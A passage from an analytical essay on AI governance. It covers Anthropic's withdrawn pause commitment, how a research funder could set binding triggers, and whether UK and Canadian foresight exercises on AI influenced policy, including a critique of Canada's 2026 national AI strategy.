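The other objection is that people will change the terms once a trigger becomes inconvenient. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models, and in February 2026 it dropped that promise. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* argues that nobody had to lie or force the company to do this, because competition had made the promise a disadvantage. Fortune (2026) reports that by June Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-resourced developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions.

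Anthropic does sometimes hold back to its own disadvantage. Amodei has said that it kept its Mythos model from release between February and June 2026 and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi accepts that this and several other decisions involved sacrifices, though in some cases the company may have had little choice. But Anthropic made these decisions as each situation arose, so they are evidence of its judgement but not of its willingness to be bound by a rule.

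People can change a trigger in good faith, since benchmarks become obsolete and a threshold written in 2023 may measure the wrong thing by 2026. The important questions are who can change it and whether they have to do so in public. Tech Trenches complains that outsiders can't see the original or new date of Anthropic's delayed training run, and that the company alone decides when it is ready. Amodei has called for laws that would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such laws would take the decision away from companies, though companies would still lobby over the thresholds.

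The funder is in a better position because it controls its own money. It can write the 10% trigger into the fellowship contracts, name an outside evaluator to decide whether the share has reached that level, and make the pause on new fellowships automatic. The board can also commit to publishing its reasons within a month if it overrules the trigger. It could still change its mind, but it would have to explain why the evidence it asked for in 2027 was no longer good enough.

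## What foresight exercises have changed in AI strategy and governance

The funder's board must publish its reasons if it overrules the trigger, so outsiders can see how the exercise affected the decision. Governments that run foresight exercises on AI seldom leave such a record. They usually report that officials "used" the results, which could mean anything from reading a summary to changing a law.

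### What counts as influence

| Kind of influence | What would show it | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| A decision changes | Papers from before and after the exercise, with different choices | The funder planned five-year fellowships and now offers two years with a possible three more |
| An option disappears | A note of the option and why people dropped it | The funder gives up a plan to cancel every fellowship in 2027 |
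| An assumption changes | The old wording and the new one | The board used to think that setting a budget meant approving each experiment |
| Somebody cites the report | A footnote or a line in a speech | The funder's annual report mentions its scenarios |

A citation is the weakest evidence that a foresight exercise changed anything, because officials can cite a report that supports a decision they had already made. Changes in people's assumptions may matter most in the long run, but they are easy to miss because people tend to forget that they used to think differently.

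It is hard to credit a foresight exercise even when a decision changes. Suppose a stress test leads a fellowship funder to add a review after two years, and in 2029 half the fellows retrain as auditors. The benefit is that they avoid wasting three years, but no one can observe the waste that was avoided. The funder's lawyers might also have suggested a review without the exercise.

Before the first workshop, the board could write down what it intends to do and how sure it is. Comparing that note with the final decision would show whether anything changed. Finding out whether an ordinary afternoon's discussion would have changed as much would take a comparison group.

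### The United Kingdom

The Government Office for Science reported in June 2026 that departments had widely used its 2023 AI scenarios to stress-test policies, and that the scenarios were "in regular demand". It did not name the departments or any policy that changed as a result. This is only weak evidence that nothing changed, because the scenarios were meant for testing policies in private, and civil servants rarely publish the options they drop.

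The Government Office for Science's *Futures tools and methods* (2024) provides case studies for every tool in the Futures Toolkit, setting out the challenge, approach and impact in each. None seems to deal with the AI scenarios. The nearest in subject is the Environment Agency's stress test, which used scenarios about wireless technology. According to the Government Office for Science's *Future of environmental monitoring* (2024), the agency had drawn up "statements of intent", such as collecting real-time data from networked sensors, and wanted to know how well each would hold up in different futures so that it could decide which to put first.

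The Food Standards Agency's Delphi came closer to the funder's problem, because it informed a decision about money and the agency had asked the question itself. The Delphi covered how the British food system might change over ten years. A short case study in the Government Office for Science's *Futures Toolkit* (2025) reports that the results "helped shape" the agency's research priorities, but doesn't mention which priorities rose or fell. It also claims that long-term planning makes policies more likely to succeed, without comparing policies made that way with any others.

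With little extra work, the Government Office for Science could learn more about whether its workshops change teams' plans. According to its *Futures, Foresight and Emerging Technologies*, any public servant can join a monthly introductory session and book a slot to discuss a project, but the office can only sometimes give a project in-depth support. When more teams want a workshop than it can serve, it could draw lots, then ask all the teams three months later, including those that missed out, what they had changed in their plans.

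Suppose the office made this comparison with 20 teams, and six of the ten that got a workshop revised their plans, against three of the ten that didn't. Luck alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. With 80 teams and the same proportions, it would do so less than one time in 100. The office would need a year or two to gather that many teams. A team that revises its plan hasn't necessarily improved it, but the comparison would still be much better evidence than "regular demand".

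### Canada

Canada allows a different kind of test. Its foresight unit published its work before ministers published a strategy, so anyone can compare the two. In 2025 the unit, Policy Horizons Canada, released ten "insights" about AI. It asked which assumptions might need challenging before they became the basis for decisions, but left readers to identify them. It then released ten more insights, followed by the scenarios of February 2026. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada published *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) in June.

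| Subject | Policy Horizons Canada | National strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Distrust could slow adoption, and certification could help | Trust makes adoption possible, so the government will certify trustworthy AI products |
| Children | Data collected in childhood could follow people into adult life | A new privacy law will protect children's information |
| Productivity | New costs could cancel out the savings from AI | Gains in labour productivity will help to raise GDP by 3% |
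| Adoption | Firms could go through hype, adoption, abandonment and re-adoption | The share of businesses using AI will rise from 12% to 60% by 2034 |
| Reluctant firms | Firms may adopt AI too early for fear of falling behind | 78% of non-users see no benefit for their products, which is "a translation problem" |
| Work | AI could push down wages and leave people with tedious checking | Adoption will help to create up to 250,000 jobs by 2031 |

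The two documents agree about trust and children but differ about the economy. Policy Horizons' influence is not the only possible explanation for the agreement. Both documents cite surveys of trust in AI that the accounting firm KPMG ran with Australian universities, so their agreement about trust may come from this shared research. On children, a privacy bill that ministers introduced in 2022 had already treated minors' information as sensitive.

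The foresight work and the strategy agree only partly, even on trust. Policy Horizons Canada describes a future in which people come to harm because they trust AI too much. In one of the later insights, Policy Horizons Canada (2025) warns that AI's errors could become harder to notice as its reasoning improves. The strategy calls trust its "north star". It includes training to help people judge what AI tells them, but a government that measures success by how much people trust AI could count excessive trust as success.

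The strategy credits a 28-member task force and a public consultation but does not mention Policy Horizons or its scenarios. The scenarios may still have had an effect. A committee of deputy ministers steered the foresight project, and some of its members may have carried ideas into the strategy without citing them. Officials may also have considered the warning about productivity and rejected it. Publication dates can't distinguish between these possibilities, but drafts and briefing notes might.

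#### The government's case

Ministers have reasons to centre their plan on AI adoption. According to the strategy, only about 8% of small and medium-sized Canadian firms have adopted AI, compared with 18% in France, 26% in Germany and 29 to 42% in the leading Nordic countries. In a study of 47 countries, Canada came 44th for AI training and literacy. The strategy also cites a Toronto hospital where unexpected deaths on the ward fell by 26% after it turned on a system that warns staff when a patient is about to get worse. Another example is a Quebec company whose AI systems raised production-line output by an average of 17%.

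Examples like these show that AI can help when people choose the task carefully. They are weak evidence of what the typical firm would gain, which is what the national forecast depends on. The government thinks companies that see no use for AI are badly informed, but those companies may be right.

The targets are also hard to test. The 12% figure is the share of firms that use AI to produce goods or services, while one version of the target refers to firms that "will have adopted AI tools". Nearly half of the owners of small and medium-sized firms have already experimented with generative AI, so adoption would reach 60% much sooner if experimenting counted.

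On the strict count, 14.5% of firms planned to use AI by mid-2026, up 2.5 percentage points in a year. At that pace, the share would be about 35% in 2034. Technologies often spread faster once they catch on, so 60% is possible, but the pace would have to double.

The strategy promises "up to" 250,000 new jobs on one page and "over" 250,000 on another. It also equates a 3% rise in GDP with nearly $200 billion. Canada's GDP is a little over $3 trillion, and 3% of that is about $100 billion, so the larger figure may be the total gain over several years. The list of outcomes gives no date for the jobs or the GDP gain.

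#### The critics

The sharpest criticism came in July 2026 from the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning research institute. It objects that the government's belief in AI's benefits is "articulated largely without evidence", and it wants Canada to slow down or pause adoption until there is conclusive evidence that a system is safe and works. The objection about evidence is fair for the economic targets, but the centre is too sure of some of its own premises. It calls language models "inherently illogical" and expects them to do worse in unfamiliar situations. That is hard to reconcile with AI systems having reached gold-medal standard a year earlier at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the problems are new each year.

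Politicians objected too. Avi Lewis, leader of the New Democratic Party, complained that the strategy had "no concern" for how wider adoption would affect workers, Global News reported. His criticism goes too far, since the government plans more mid-career training and alliances of employers and unions in six sectors. But it estimates only the jobs AI will create, not those it may destroy.

Manjengwa (2026), in *Six key takeaways from Canada's AI strategy*, makes the same point more carefully, arguing that a fivefold rise in adoption will affect the labour market in some way. Canada might lose 10,000 jobs to AI in the next year, or 10 million, so the government should prepare for a range of scenarios. Manjengwa also notes that the AI safety institute gets about 2% of the money, while AI companies are warning about systems that could build their own successors. Manjengwa leads AI education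 at Mila, a research institute that the strategy funds, and so had some reason not to criticise the strategy.

In one of the government's existing scenarios, employers lay people off to make way for AI and then ask them to come back. Officials could have tested the 60% target against that scenario and published the result, to show how the plan would hold up if firms adopt AI and then abandon it. The strategy contains no such test. Ministers promise to keep reviewing the strategy, but they haven't named the signposts that would make them change it.

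The public record contains no evidence that Canada's foresight work changed a decision in the strategy. On productivity, the strategy relies on an assumption that the foresight unit had questioned four months earlier.

### Why results don't reach decisions

Researchers were studying how to evaluate foresight long before governments had AI strategies. In 2006, Luke Georghiou and Michael Keenan pointed out that national foresight programmes have different aims. Some advise on a policy, some build support for a goal, and some bring together people who wouldn't otherwise meet. Checking only whether policy changed is unfair to the last kind. They also argued that foresight is one influence among many, and that its effect depends on whether the organisations it is meant for can use the results in their planning.

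That explanation fits AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and finance ministries set budgets on their own calendars, so scenarios that arrive a month late can't inform spending decisions until the next year's budget, and by then someone has usually published newer ones.

Officials also have good reasons not to act on forecasts. An official who learns from Sarma and colleagues' RAND report how much a question's framing can shift the dates experts give for human-level AI may reasonably decide not to rely on such surveys. Roadmaps that leave out the limits of their evidence are also hard to act on, because readers who can't tell which parts are well supported have little reason to reallocate funding.

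Most case studies of government foresight look at single projects or units rather than governments as a whole, according to *Effective foresight by governments*, from the OECD's public-sector innovation unit (OPSI). One exception is the Government Office for Science's *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world*, which compares eight countries, including Canada, Finland and Singapore. It draws on a literature review, interviews and a workshop with leading practitioners.

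The School of International Futures, which did that research, also advises governments on foresight, so it had an interest in finding that foresight works. The study covered only countries that had built up foresight systems over the years. With no other countries for comparison, it can describe what such systems have in common but can't show that they lead to better policies.

The OECD's *A framework for rethinking institutional set-ups for anticipatory innovation* describes a framework that covers a country's wider culture, its government, its network of foresight bodies and their skills. Lithuania, Italy and Malta used it to draw up plans for making foresight a permanent part of government. It is too early to know whether these plans will improve the countries' policies.

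#### Evidence from firms

The best-known evidence that foresight improves results comes from companies, whose published profits make results easier to measure. In 2018 René Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum reported on about 80 large firms that they had rated in 2008 on how much foresight each needed, given how quickly its industry was changing, and on how well developed its foresight practices were. A firm counted as well prepared if its practices matched its needs, but not if it did far more than a slowly changing industry required.

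Seven years later, the well-prepared firms were 33% more profitable than the average, and their market value had grown three times as fast. Measuring foresight before results was a good design because it rules out that firms took up foresight only after they became rich.

A correlation between foresight and profits doesn't rule out good management as the cause of both. In a hypothetical group of 80 firms, half are well run and have profit margins of 12%, and half are badly run and have margins of 6%. Foresight has no effect on profits, but 30 of the well-run firms practise it and only ten of the others do. The firms that practise foresight would have an average margin of 10.5% and the rest 7.5%, so foresight would seem to raise margins by 40%.

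Firms that went bankrupt or merged before 2015 would also be missing from the results. The study doesn't cover any single decision, so a company can't use it to learn which of its foresight practices helped. It gives some reason to think that successful firms habitually practice foresight. The study is even less useful to a government, because a ministry has no share price and can't go bankrupt by misjudging AI.

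### Objections to foresight as an institution

Many people who have attended a futures workshop suspect that it was for show. The British scenarios carry the line "This is not a statement of policy", and Policy Horizons says its work doesn't necessarily represent the government's views and offers no specific policy guidance, so nobody has to respond to these documents.

The distance does have a benefit, because it let Policy Horizons write that AI may not solve Canada's productivity problem, a statement that a minister about to launch an AI strategy would not have signed. Governments can keep that freedom and make the findings harder to ignore by requiring ministers to reply. In Finland, the government presents a report on the future once in each parliamentary term, and parliament's Committee for the Future responds to it. The Canadian government could likewise have added two pages to its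 strategy explaining which of the 20 insights it accepted.

Another complaint is that the sponsor chooses the questions. Canada's consultation ran for 30 days in October 2025, and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) reports over 64,600 responses to 26 questions, under eight headings the department had chosen in advance. Policy Horizons also chose its own topics, and none of its first ten insights is about jobs or about AI that does AI research.

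Taking the choice away from sponsors could make them less likely to use the results, though. The Food Standards Agency used its Delphi because it wanted to know the answer. A fair division would be for the sponsor to name the decision and outsiders to name the uncertainties.

Critics also worry that the experts come from the industry. This is a reasonable concern for the British scenarios, which drew on companies as well as universities and government. But most of the 38 experts Policy Horizons thanks by name for the Canadian insights are academics, and none works for a company that builds the leading models. Two of them, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, write *AI as Normal Technology* and are well known for doubting that AI will change things fast. If the funder relied on this list, it would hear very little from anyone who expects automated research by 2028.

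The public gets even less of a say. Over 11,300 people took part in the Canadian consultation, but they were volunteers, and the department used software to sort what they wrote. Polls in the strategy show that 36% of Canadians think AI is harmful to society, 34% think it is good, and half see it as a threat to humanity. The government responded that Canadians need to trust in AI's promise. Nothing the public said would probably have changed this premise.

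Members of the public can contribute to foresight on AI, although foresight teams often say the subject is too technical for them. Seaman, Bellamy and Radukic (2026) describe a British public dialogue in which people spent about 13.5 hours on the skills that AI will require and suggested policies. But the project began in November 2023 and the report appeared in January 2026, by which time AI had moved from chatbots to agents. It might be better to ask the public about values, such as whether a shortage of safety researchers is worse than some wasted fellowships, because those answers should go out of date more slowly than answers about technology.

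Expert work also goes out of date. The 2023 British scenarios became public in April 2025, and the office replaced them 14 months later. The 2025 Canadian insights include an old forecast that there could be 75 billion internet-connected devices by 2025, but industry counts for that year are nearer 20 billion.

Scenarios can go out of date even though they aren't predictions, because a department learns very little from testing a policy against conditions that have already passed. When the British office reviewed its five critical uncertainties after three years, it found that they still captured the main questions and kept them with small changes. The range of outcomes for each one, however, was out of date. A small team could revise those ranges every six months without holding new workshops or writing new stories.

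### When an exercise has mattered

The best British example is *Future Flooding*, which the government's Foresight programme published in 2004. It used four scenarios to estimate how yearly flood damage might grow by the 2080s, from about £1 billion at the time to around £20 billion in the worst scenario. The environment department, which was responsible for flood defences in England, had sponsored the project and drew on the results the following year in its new flood strategy, *Making Space for Water*.

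Ministers later promised to raise yearly spending on flood defence from about £600 million to £800 million, but they did so in July 2007, during severe floods. The floods probably did more to persuade the Treasury than any report could, so the strategy is better evidence of foresight's influence than the spending increase is.

The semiconductor industry's roadmap had a clearer effect because the companies that drew it up also had to build the chips. Similarly, the Food Standards Agency asked a question about its own budget. In each of these cases, the people who paid for the exercise or took part in it controlled the decision, which was already pending. The flood project also produced an answer in pounds per year, which could go directly into a budget.

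The public AI exercises mostly lack these conditions. The Government Office for Science and Policy Horizons don't set AI policy, and they wrote for every department at once, so no particular official had to act by a set date. Their scenarios may be useful, but a department has to turn them into a test of its own plan, and so far none has published such a test.
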